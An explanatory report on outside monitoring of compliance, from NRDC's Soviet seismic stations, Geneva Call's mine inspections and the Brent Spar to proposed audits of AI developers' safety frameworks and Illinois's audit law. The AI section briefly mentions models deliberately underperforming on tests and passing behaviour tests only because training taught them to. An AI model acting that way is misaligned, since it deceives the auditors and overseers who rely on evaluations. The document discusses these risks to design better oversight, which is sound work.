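In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the purpose as showing that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, and estimates NRDC's first-year costs at $2.4 million. Most of the American money came from foundations, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987). But the project still needed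 official permission, and the Soviet leadership endorsed it in a decision headed *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* on 9 July 1986, the same day the American team set up the first station.

The three Soviet stations formed a triangle around the test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, at distances of 200 to 300 km. The Americans could not enter the site. From 1987 the stations had seismometers at the bottom of boreholes up to 100 metres deep, where there is less background vibration. In *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*, a history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) report that three such stations could detect an explosion equivalent to about 10 tonnes of TNT and locate it to within 3 to 5 km. The Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to 15,000 tonnes. To check the system, the scientists set off chemical explosions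 of 10 and 20 tonnes, and the stations recorded all of them clearly.

The monitors also had to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion produces relatively more high-frequency vibration, which a trained seismologist can recognise. During one trial, the seismograph began to move two minutes before the scheduled blast, and many of those present thought the explosives had gone off early. Holly Eissler, a seismologist from San Diego, saw at once that the signal came from a distant earthquake.

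The Soviet authorities set conditions on the monitoring, and a Soviet Academy of Sciences and NRDC *Memorandum of Understanding* (1986) stated that the research didn't require recording weapons tests. When the Soviet Union prepared to resume testing in early 1987, it ordered the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who led the project, had unsuccessfully asked Mikhail Gorbachev for permission to keep recording. The Soviets gave the same order before every test that year. Because the order revealed that a test was coming, NRDC was able to tell reporters to expect another one, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Atomic Test Expected Soon* reported.

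The shutdowns were a smaller weakness than the timing of the equipment, because the stations were running during the moratorium, when a secret test would have been a breach. NRDC planned to install the borehole instruments in January 1987, but the moratorium expired on 1 January, so only the simpler surface instruments were in place during the moratorium. Soviet staff also ran two of the three stations.

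The stations also surrounded only one of the two main Soviet test sites. On 1 August 1986 there was a seismic event near the other, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Data from stations in the region were not enough to identify it, but recordings from much farther away later showed that it was an earthquake, according to Smith in *Geosciences*.

Cochran didn't think the stations were scientifically essential. He told reporters that the existing network outside the Soviet Union could already detect small explosions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification* (1986). Seismologists who took part in the project told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists already knew most of the results. The project's main achievement was to demonstrate those results to politicians.

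One of those results concerned the Reagan administration's formal finding that the Soviet Union had probably broken a 1974 treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to the equivalent of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Seismic waves lose less energy in the rock of Kazakhstan than in Nevada, so an explosion in Kazakhstan produces a signal more than twice as strong as one of the same size in Nevada. *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (Cochran 1990) argues that American analysts had underestimated this difference and therefore overestimated the size of Soviet tests. Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, had an interest in saying so, but he could cite a 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which concluded that Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

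The US government had the technical ability to run such a project itself but little desire to. It refused to let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed station sites around the Nevada test site unless they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of a rival measurement method it preferred, so the Soviet seismologists had to choose the sites without seeing them. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC credits the vote partly to its project, but negotiators dropped the measure before it became law.

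The lasting effect was on official monitoring. In 1988 the US government began paying for the American side of the seismic programme, and in 1990 the two governments agreed a protocol that let each use seismic stations inside the other's territory. NRDC's share of the credit is unclear, since Gorbachev wanted an agreement anyway. The question of a penalty never arose, because the Soviet Union ended its moratorium openly and broke no law by doing so.

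### Inspecting armed groups that signed a pledge

Armed groups can't join treaties, even though they fight in most wars. Geneva Call, a Swiss NGO, offers them a substitute called the Deed of Commitment, in which they promise not to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. By February 2012, 41 groups from ten countries and territories had signed. *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011), written by two Geneva Call staff members, describes how the NGO monitors this pledge.

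An armed group that signs Geneva Call's pledge against anti-personnel mines agrees in advance to field inspections, and Geneva Call alone decides when to make one. The group can restrict inspections only for urgent security reasons, whereas the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty banning these mines, lets governments put anything sensitive off limits. Geneva Call also collects reports from the groups themselves and information from journalists, aid workers and local campaigners.

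The groups appear to have cooperated very well. Of the 41 groups, 38 reported on their own conduct, and Geneva Call visited 29. It asked six to answer allegations, and all six replied, four of them after an internal investigation. No group refused a visit, but governments blocked visits to five groups by denying access to the territory.

In November 2006 a UN monitoring group reported that Ethiopia had sent 180 anti-personnel mines and 340 mines of unspecified type to the authorities in Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia. Ethiopia and Puntland both denied it. Geneva Call asked the UN group for its evidence and got no answer. In July 2007 a Geneva Call team inspected weapons stores in several of the military camps named in the report. It found 12 anti-vehicle mines, which Geneva Call's pledge allows, and 48 anti-personnel mines that Puntland had declared three years earlier. Geneva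 Call concluded that there was no evidence of a violation.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because eight months had passed since the report, long enough to move or use a few crates of mines. The 48 declared mines were destroyed in 2008, but specialists later destroyed another 460 in Puntland, so either the declaration had been incomplete or many more mines turned up afterwards. Bongard and Somer accept that it is very hard to know whether a group has declared everything.

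In the southern Philippines, the difficulty was partly about what the pledge banned. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group, signed the pledge and was soon accused of using mines. It told a Geneva Call mission in 2002 that it had used bombs set off by pulling a string, which it thought the pledge allowed. The mission decided that these bombs were banned because a victim could sometimes set one off by accident, and the group agreed to stop using them. The Philippine government, citing security, had refused the mission's foreign technical experts clearance to go into the field, so the mission reached its decision without their visiting it.

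New allegations followed in 2008, mostly from the army and police. The government said the rebels had laid mines, the rebels denied it, and nearly all potential witnesses had fled. Geneva Call couldn't reach a conclusion from a distance, so it persuaded both sides to accept another mission in 2009.

Governments often couldn't do this work, because a state at war with an armed group can't easily inspect its weapons. The only sanction for breaking the pledge is publicity, so the pledge can have an effect without any state imposing a penalty. Bongard and Somer report that signatories have destroyed more than 20,000 stored mines, and that Geneva Call found conclusive evidence of a violation in only one case, in the Philippines. But the groups that sign are probably the ones most willing to give up mines. The two heaviest users of mines that Bongard and Somer name, the FARC in Colombia and the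 Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, operated in countries where no group had signed.

### A treaty procedure that governments never used

The governments that joined the Ottawa Convention made a similar promise, but the treaty does not provide for routine inspections. In 1998 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines set up Landmine Monitor to report on whether governments kept that promise. The treaty gives Landmine Monitor no role and no right of entry. Landmine Monitor works through a network of researchers. Between 1999 and 2009 it identified 21 governments that had allegedly used anti-personnel mines, and armed groups that had used them in at least 28 countries. Governments now accept its reports as part of how the treaty works.

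Member governments have been much less willing to act on allegations. Under Article 8 of the treaty, any member can demand an explanation from another, which has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, a majority of members can send a fact-finding mission without the accused member's consent. According to Bongard and Somer, no member had formally invoked the procedure, despite serious and credible allegations against several members. Governments preferred to raise concerns informally, and two accused members reportedly carried out their own investigations.

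The alleged shipment to Puntland allows an unusually direct comparison between states and a private monitor, since each could investigate one side of it. Ethiopia, the alleged sender, belonged to the Ottawa Convention, so the other members could have voted to send investigators there. They sent none, although the presidents of two of their annual meetings asked the UN group about the allegation. Geneva Call, which had far less power and money, inspected the recipient's weapons stores.

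Governments here had the legal means to investigate and chose not to use them. One reason may be that, without routine inspections, any request for a special one looks like an accusation. Trevor Findlay, an arms control specialist quoted by Bongard and Somer, predicted in 1999 that members would find such a request politically inflammatory, however reasonable the grounds. Geneva Call's routine visits may make its investigations easier to accept. Landmine Monitor can publicize a violation, but any formal response depends on the treaty's member governments.

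### Global Witness inside and outside the diamond scheme

Global Witness, a British NGO, investigated how diamonds paid for war in Angola in the 1990s. Its work helped create the Kimberley Process, a scheme in which governments certify that their rough diamond exports have not financed conflict. The group then became an official observer, according to Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011). This let it attend meetings, but governments ran the scheme.

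Global Witness found it easier to learn of abuses than to get the Kimberley Process to act on them. In 2008 the Zimbabwean army seized the Marange diamond fields and killed around 200 miners, according to the group's statement in *Global Witness leaves Kimberley Process* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). The scheme later authorised two companies operating there to export their diamonds. Global Witness and other NGOs walked out of a meeting in Kinshasa in June 2011, and Global Witness left the scheme that December. Campbell's *Global Witness Leaves Kimberley Process* identifies the Marange decision as the immediate cause. Ford (2011) reported that the group also complained about the scheme's failure to deal with conflict diamonds from Ivory Coast and blatant rule-breaking by Venezuela.

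The complaint about Venezuela concerned compliance, since a member had broken the rules and the others did little about it. The complaint about Marange was largely about the rules themselves. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that rebels sell to fund wars against legitimate governments, so violence by a government's own army falls outside the definition, and an honest inspector could have approved the exports. Global Witness wanted governments to make a broader commitment than they had.

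Global Witness said that most of the governments running the scheme showed no interest in reform. It was a party to a bitter dispute, but the Marange decision gives its claim some support. Only the scheme's governments could impose penalties, such as a ban on a country's diamonds.

By leaving, the group lost its seat at meetings but also removed its name from a scheme it no longer believed in. The diamond industry evidently valued that name. The World Diamond Council, a trade body, said it regretted the decision and asked the group to reconsider (Erika W., 2011, *Kimberley Process Fair Trade Diamond News Roundup December 2011*). An observer may therefore gain some influence by threatening to leave, though it can carry out the threat only once.

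### Chasing the Thunder

The Thunder was a Nigerian-flagged trawler that illegally caught toothfish, an expensive fish from cold southern waters. Interpol, which passes information between national police forces, had listed it as wanted since 2013, but no government had tried to stop it, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Sharman. Countries had promised by treaty to control fishing in those waters, but the main authority over a ship on the high seas is the country whose flag it flies, which in this case was distant Nigeria.

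Sea Shepherd had no legal access to the Thunder but was free to follow it. The chase began in December 2014 and cost over $1.5 million. It ended in April 2015, when the Thunder sank off São Tomé, in West Africa. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Sharman say the captain sank the ship deliberately to hide the evidence. Sea Shepherd's crew boarded the ship as it sank and took the logbook, phones, computers and a toothfish weighing about 90 kg. They then escorted the Thunder's captain and crew to shore.

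State authorities still had to arrest and try the men. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Sharman write that Interpol made the arrests, but Interpol has no officers with powers of arrest, so national authorities must have made them. A court in São Tomé convicted the captain and two senior crew members, using evidence from Sea Shepherd. Interpol would not publicly acknowledge the group's help, although one of its officials said anonymously that the group was "getting results".

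The case is good evidence that governments could have acted earlier. If a charity with two ships could follow the Thunder for months, several navies could have done so too. The case is weaker evidence that private pursuit is a practical way to police the oceans, given what it cost to stop one boat. The boarding succeeded partly because the ship was sinking. If it had stayed afloat, the crew might have thrown the evidence overboard.

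### Air samples and factory visits in China

The investigation of CFC-11 combined two kinds of evidence, and neither investigator could have collected both. CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer, and under the Montreal Protocol governments promised to end nearly all production by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Somebody was probably making it again, most likely in East Asia, but the researchers couldn't identify a factory from air samples taken at distant stations.

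The Environmental Investigation Agency, a London-based NGO that specialises in undercover work, had no official access to Chinese factories either. Its investigators approached foam makers, and in July 2018 it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11. Some said most of their industry used it too. These admissions plausibly explained the scientists' finding, but they couldn't establish how much of the gas was escaping across the country, since salesmen may exaggerate or repeat gossip.

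Further measurements settled most of that question in 2019, when scientists using stations in South Korea and Japan traced 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected foam makers and prosecuted some offenders, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Only the state could close factories or bring charges. It is unclear whether officials had previously ignored the illegal trade or failed to notice it. Given the timing, the publicity probably helped prompt the crackdown, but the NGO and the scientists published within two months of each other, so their separate effects are impossible to measure.

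### Greenpeace's error over the Brent Spar

Private monitors can also be badly wrong. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the deep Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy and took samples, and Greenpeace wrongly announced that it still held about 5,500 tonnes of oil, far more than Shell had said. Protests and boycotts spread across northern Europe, and Shell abandoned its plan in June.

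In September Greenpeace apologised to Shell. Its activists had taken their samples from a pipe leading to the storage tanks instead of from the tanks. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian firm that inspects ships and offshore structures, then surveyed the buoy for Shell and estimated that it held about 100 tonnes of oil or less, which meant Greenpeace's figure had been more than 50 times too high.

Greenpeace corrected the figure promptly by the standards of such disputes, and it deserves some credit for doing so before the survey was finished. But the correction came more than two months after Shell had given in, and Shell didn't return to its original plan. Greenpeace argued that it opposed dumping at sea in principle, so the figure had never been central. That may be true of Greenpeace, but many people who boycotted Shell had presumably heard the figure.

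The correction was possible because the buoy was still there to measure and Shell could afford to hire a respected surveyor. A small fishing company facing a similar accusation would have more trouble clearing its name.

Governments make such errors too, and theirs can take longer to correct. The Reagan administration repeated its claim about Soviet tests for years. The results of a joint experiment with the Soviet Union could have helped outsiders check the claim, but Cochran complained in 1990 that they were still classified even though Moscow did not object to their release.

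### Who controlled access and penalties

The six monitors depended on governments in different ways.

| Monitor | Access | Who could restrict it | Why states had not done the job | Who could impose a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRDC | Stations near the test site | The Soviet government | The US government was unwilling | Nobody, since the moratorium was voluntary |
| Geneva Call | Inspections agreed in advance | The government controlling the territory | Often unable | Geneva Call, through publicity only |
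| Landmine Monitor | None under the treaty | Any government, within its borders | Mostly unwilling | Members of the treaty |
| Global Witness | A place at meetings | The governments running the scheme | Mostly unwilling | The same governments |
| Sea Shepherd | None, apart from following the ship | Nobody, on the open sea | Able but unwilling | A court in São Tomé |
| Environmental Investigation Agency | Undercover contact with companies | The companies, if they grew suspicious | Unclear | The Chinese government |

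Access mattered most where violations left little trace outside. Geneva Call needed to get inside locked stores because mines kept there can't be seen from outside. Scientists abroad could measure CFC-11 without permission because the gas spread through the atmosphere. The NRDC case fell in between, since distant stations could already detect most explosions and nearby ones mainly made small explosions easier to detect.

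Access to an organisation can mean anything from inspecting its premises to attending its meetings. Geneva Call's terms were the strongest on paper because groups consented to visits before anyone had accused them of anything. A group that later refused a visit would be breaking its pledge, and Geneva Call could publicise that. NRDC had to keep negotiating with the Soviet authorities, who withdrew permission to record whenever a test was due. Global Witness had a permanent seat but nothing to inspect and no way to make the scheme act on what it knew.

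### Why famous cases mislead about success rates

Case histories are useful for explaining how monitoring works or fails. A statistical study might record the Puntland inspection as a single visit with no violation found. A case history would also include the eight-month delay, the unanswered letters and the 460 extra mines, which help a reader judge how reliable the finding is.

These case histories are poor evidence of how often monitoring succeeds. People write about the Thunder because it sank after a dramatic chase. If ten groups each pursued an illegal fishing boat, nine lost it, and newspapers covered only the tenth chase, which ended in a conviction, pursuit would look almost infallible. Much of the evidence on these cases also comes from people who took part. NRDC wrote its own status report, Geneva Call's staff wrote the account of Geneva Call, and Global Witness explained its own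 departure.

Geneva Call at least reports some totals for 2000 to early 2012: 41 signatories, six requests for explanations, and three missions to investigate allegations on the spot. It rarely had to investigate an allegation in the field, but the totals don't show how many violations went unreported or whether the signatories would have given up mines anyway.

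## Designs for checking an AI developer against its safety framework

Armed groups that sign Geneva Call's pledge agree to inspections in advance, but few AI developers have done so. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025, but *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) names only Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, as having committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they follow theirs. The paper proposes how such a review could work, supported mostly by research on audits in other industries.

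### Why a weak framework is easy to follow

A developer can pass a compliance review by keeping to its framework, yet fail an adequacy review because the framework is too weak. For example, developer A might promise to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons at least 30 days before release, and miss the deadline for one model in twenty. Developer B might promise to "consider biological risks where appropriate". A would fail a compliance review and B would pass, although A's testing probably protects the public much better.

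Real frameworks contain promises like B's. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 framework, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. Anthropic keeps this promise whether or not it consults anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with if-then commitments that state when the company must consult an expert.

Published compliance reviews could make frameworks worse. A developer that expects to be embarrassed by a missed deadline has a reason to drop the deadline from the next edition of its framework, much as companies in Lyon and Maxwell's model disclose less when activists punish selective disclosure. An adequacy review would reveal the change, but the reviewer would have to judge how much risk is acceptable. Homewood and colleagues offer the more modest remedy of having the reviewer list every commitment too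 vague to check. If the company published that list, readers would at least know how much a "compliant" verdict covered.

### Six questions about a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues divide the design of a review into six questions and suggest three answers to each, from least to most ambitious. A company can choose a more ambitious answer to some questions than to others.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
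|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| What sources do they use? | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | Also internal procedures and reports, and staff interviews | Also working messages, system logs and technical tests |
| How do they assess compliance? | Grade the framework's own wording | Use a short list of specific checks | Use a detailed list of specific checks |
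| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for major customers, industry bodies and government | A summary, with detailed results for the same groups |
| How do findings affect decisions? | They delay nothing | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in more key areas |
| When does it happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

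The Big Four firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues published their paper. Hiring both fills the gaps in expertise but doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to keep a large client. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend choosing a reviewer that sells the company no other services, though the reviewer would still depend on the company for its fee.

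In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to a more lenient one. Government certification of the agencies didn't prevent this. The Gujarat experiment supports the comparison, since auditors there reported far more accurately once plants could no longer choose or pay them and other engineers re-checked their readings.

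To assess compliance with a general promise, a reviewer needs something specific to check. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a promise to keep a model's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe) accurate after release. The company could break this promise into controls: two named employees monitor the safety case, staff review the threats every quarter, and a meeting follows each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls and answers yes or no for each. Homewood and colleagues also describe a five-level scale, from improvised to optimised, for grading how well a company runs a process, but they think it probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

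The answers on disclosure and decisions leave the company a good deal of control. Homewood and colleagues recommend considering having the reviewer write the summary, which would make it harder to slant than if the company wrote it. They also suggest that a company decide before the review which releases or training runs it would delay if it failed the review. But they let the company ignore findings it disagrees with, so a developer in a hurry to release a model could dispute a finding that would delay the release.

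Timing creates a similar problem. A company that picks the review date can wait until its records look good, and staff who know an annual review is coming can behave better for a few weeks. Tying reviews to model releases means the scrutiny comes when it matters most, but that is also when the company will most resist a delay. None of the three packages includes unannounced visits like those the engineering colleges made in Gujarat.

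Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious package for their first review. The minimalist one would verify very little. Accountants would read board minutes and grade vaguely worded promises, and the public would learn only that a review had taken place. It might be worthwhile as practice, provided nobody treats it as evidence that the company kept its promises.

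### What each kind of access can reveal

Suppose a reviewer wants to check whether a developer tested whether a model could help with biological weapons before releasing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of access that might help, each with a different part of the question.

A reviewer can find out what the model can do by querying it. If the reviewer also gets a version without the usual safeguards, the answers show how dangerous the model would be if those safeguards failed. However, queries can't show whether or when the company ran its own test.

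A reviewer with access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can study the model more closely and look for signs that it deliberately performs badly on tests. With enough technical access, the reviewer can also check that the model on sale is the one the company tested.

A reviewer can use training records and logs of computing use to find models that the developer never mentioned. If the developer's computers did far more work than its declared projects required, the reviewer has a reason to ask what else it was training.

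Decision records, such as release checklists, approval emails and meeting minutes, are the most direct evidence of whether a developer followed its framework. They can show that a test report came two days after the release, or that a manager approved the release over the safety team's objection.

Staff interviews can reveal what approval records leave out, such as that the safety team had only one afternoon to read a model's results before approving it. But employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, want to protect the value of their shares, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues add that employees may also hold back because a court might later find the company negligent if a review shows that it knew about a danger and did nothing. The researchers suggest anonymous surveys and private interviews, along with a clear statement from management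 of what employees may say.

Ordinary office records are often more useful than model weights for a compliance review, and the weights are also among the most valuable things a thief could take. Weights matter more for judging adequacy. Because the company wrote the records, a reviewer still needs some technical access to confirm that they are true, for instance by repeating a test and comparing the results.

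Companies reasonably worry that giving outside reviewers access creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused through third parties at publicly traded firms between 2000 and 2020. Reviewers can reduce the risk by working on company premises, using company laptops and letting the company log which files they open.

### Four levels of assurance

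Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | Example of a claim it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to versions of one system, written statements, a few interviews | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Differences between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
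| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, staff in several departments | The company's tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rule for this model | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years | All models including weights, training data, power to examine any system or decision | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Elaborate fraud, compromised monitoring equipment |
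| 4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Checking a developer against its safety framework requires at least a Level 2 audit, because auditors at Level 1 take the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues described Level 1 as the peak of current practice in January 2026. They recommended Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

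They roughly estimated that Level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, Level 2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They thought Level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027 if investment began soon. At Level 3, someone other than the company has to pay the auditor, which would remove the incentive that Scholl objects to.

An accurate audit can also mislead, because it covers only certain systems at a certain time. A company may have a well-controlled public chatbot and a riskier model that only its own staff use, and a good audit of the chatbot doesn't assess the other model. A company can also make a report out of date by changing a safety filter the day after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to name the version and settings it covers and to lapse automatically when either changes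 materially. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to count the refusal against it.

The proposal comes from people with an interest in its success. Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models. The levels still deserve consideration, and the proposal describes with unusual frankness what each kind of audit would miss, but its estimates of cost and feasibility need testing.

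### How many records a reviewer has to check

A Level 2 auditor looks at samples, so the value of the audit depends on how many records the auditor sees and who picks them. Suppose a framework requires a safety officer to approve every exception to a security rule, and 2% of exceptions went ahead without approval. A randomly drawn record has a 98% chance of being clean, so the chance of finding at least one violation among n records is:

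1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a company breaks a rule in 2% of its records, a random sample of 60 records has about a 70% chance of including at least one violation, and a sample of 149 has about a 95% chance. A reviewer who finds no violations in 60 records can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the company broke the rule less than about 5% of the time, but not that it always followed the rule.

Neither figure holds if the company picks the records. It could hand over 149 clean records out of thousands, and the reviewer would have no chance of finding a violation. Even an honest company might choose the tidiest files to save time.

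Drawing records at random isn't enough if the log is incomplete. Suppose there were 1,000 exceptions, 20 of them unapproved, and 15 of the unapproved ones were never logged. A random sample of 60 from the 985 logged exceptions would include an unapproved one only about 27% of the time. The reviewer therefore needs to check the log against evidence that the people who keep it don't control. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing public documents with private ones, accounting for the company's use of computing power, and giving employees a protected way to report what is missing.

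The reviewer must also be able to recognise a violation from the record. If half the unapproved exceptions look normal on paper, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 60 records falls from 70% to about 45%. This is another reason to write specific rules, since a missing signature is much easier to spot than a failure to give a risk "appropriate consideration".

Sampling works for decisions that a company makes often, but it is likely to miss a single serious breach. A random sample of 60 records out of 1,000 has only a 6% chance of including any particular one. A developer may release only a few major models a year, and one reckless release could matter more than hundreds of missing signatures, so a sensible reviewer would check every release and sample the routine decisions.

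### Whether there is enough to verify

All these designs assume that companies make claims an auditor can test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies mostly don't make such claims about the most serious danger, loss of control, which is the possibility that AI systems escape human direction. She describes their claims about it as "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and says no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There are also no settled methods for measuring the risk. A model may score well on a test of good behaviour because it learned in training to pass that test.

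Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in, thinks outsiders should investigate as scientists would and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. She doesn't oppose auditing, but thinks this should come first. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge how well the evaluators investigated, which they can't do from a verdict alone, so it would be harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

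She accepts that full openness is impossible. The METR report included an appendix on its methods but left out the prompts and code the investigators used.

Advocates of auditing had already answered parts of her argument. Brundage and colleagues agree that verifying a trivial claim, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system", is of little use. They want auditors to judge companies against laws, industry standards and good practice as well as the companies' own promises. Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed private verifiers, likewise says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that verifiers should test the models themselves, with their own methods, instead of confirming a company's paperwork.

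That deals with vague promises, but it requires standards that don't yet exist for loss of control. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier AI. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what should come first. Cotra wants the evidence needed for good standards, while the advocates want to build the auditing profession now and improve its standards along the way.

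The advocates have a stronger reply on secrecy. Some evidence would help an attacker if published, such as details of how a model assists with biological weapons, so outsiders can judge it only through someone they trust to see it. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes a compromise in which the company publishes a redacted report on its risks, and outside experts with no conflict of interest read the full version and say publicly whether the redactions hide important evidence. Readers would get most of the facts and rely on the experts' judgement only for the rest.

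Cotra's objection is also weaker for simple procedural promises, because an auditor does not need a science of loss of control to establish whether a company ran a test before a release.

### What the law requires

Illinois was the first American state to make such audits compulsory. Its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The law requires yearly audits of developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets those conditions, whichever is later.

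DLA Piper (2026) notes that the laws of Illinois, California and New York all require the developers they cover to publish safety frameworks and comply with them. A developer that breaks a framework it wrote itself may therefore break the law in those states. The Illinois law also lists subjects a framework must address, including how the developer sets its risk thresholds and protects its model weights. This rules out an empty framework, but Hunton's summary includes nothing about how strict the thresholds have to be.

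According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, have no financial conflicts, and assess both the developer's internal controls and its "substantial compliance" with the law. The developer still hires the auditor, and must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Lawyers' accounts differ on what the state receives. Greenberg Traurig describes the redacted version, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says officials get the full report. Without the full report, officials would have trouble telling whether the redactions were justified.

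OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, an industry group, complained that it would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits. His reply addresses the supply of auditors more than the lack of standards. Under the law, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports, but those for frontier AI are still being written. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

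Neither California's SB 53 (September 2025) nor New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) required an independent audit when Illinois acted, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California later passed auditing laws in September 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

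According to Homewood and colleagues, the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommended that companies assess whether they would keep to their frameworks. A company could make this assessment with its own staff. Fathom describes a pilot that Connecticut authorised in May 2026, in which the state sets safety goals and independent experts check the products of companies that volunteer.

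## Scoring AI developers' promises from public evidence

Few outside auditors have seen an AI developer's internal records, so researchers and campaigners have done most of the checking of companies' promises, using only what the companies publish. Some score many companies against a common list of questions, while others accuse a single company of breaking a specific promise.

### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

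In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by the end of 2024. The eight commitments were too vague to score directly, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, a company earned the point for empowering its trust and safety team if it named such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

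The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every question independently, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company scored zero if they found no adequate evidence, whether it had ignored the promise or merely said nothing about it.

OpenAI scored highest with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest with 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

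There was least evidence about the companies' promise to protect model weights from theft. The average score for this commitment is 17 per cent in the paper's summary but 23 per cent in its results section. The difference comes from one company, Palantir, which scores zero in the text and 100 per cent in the table of results. The next lowest average, 34 per cent, was for the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws in AI systems.

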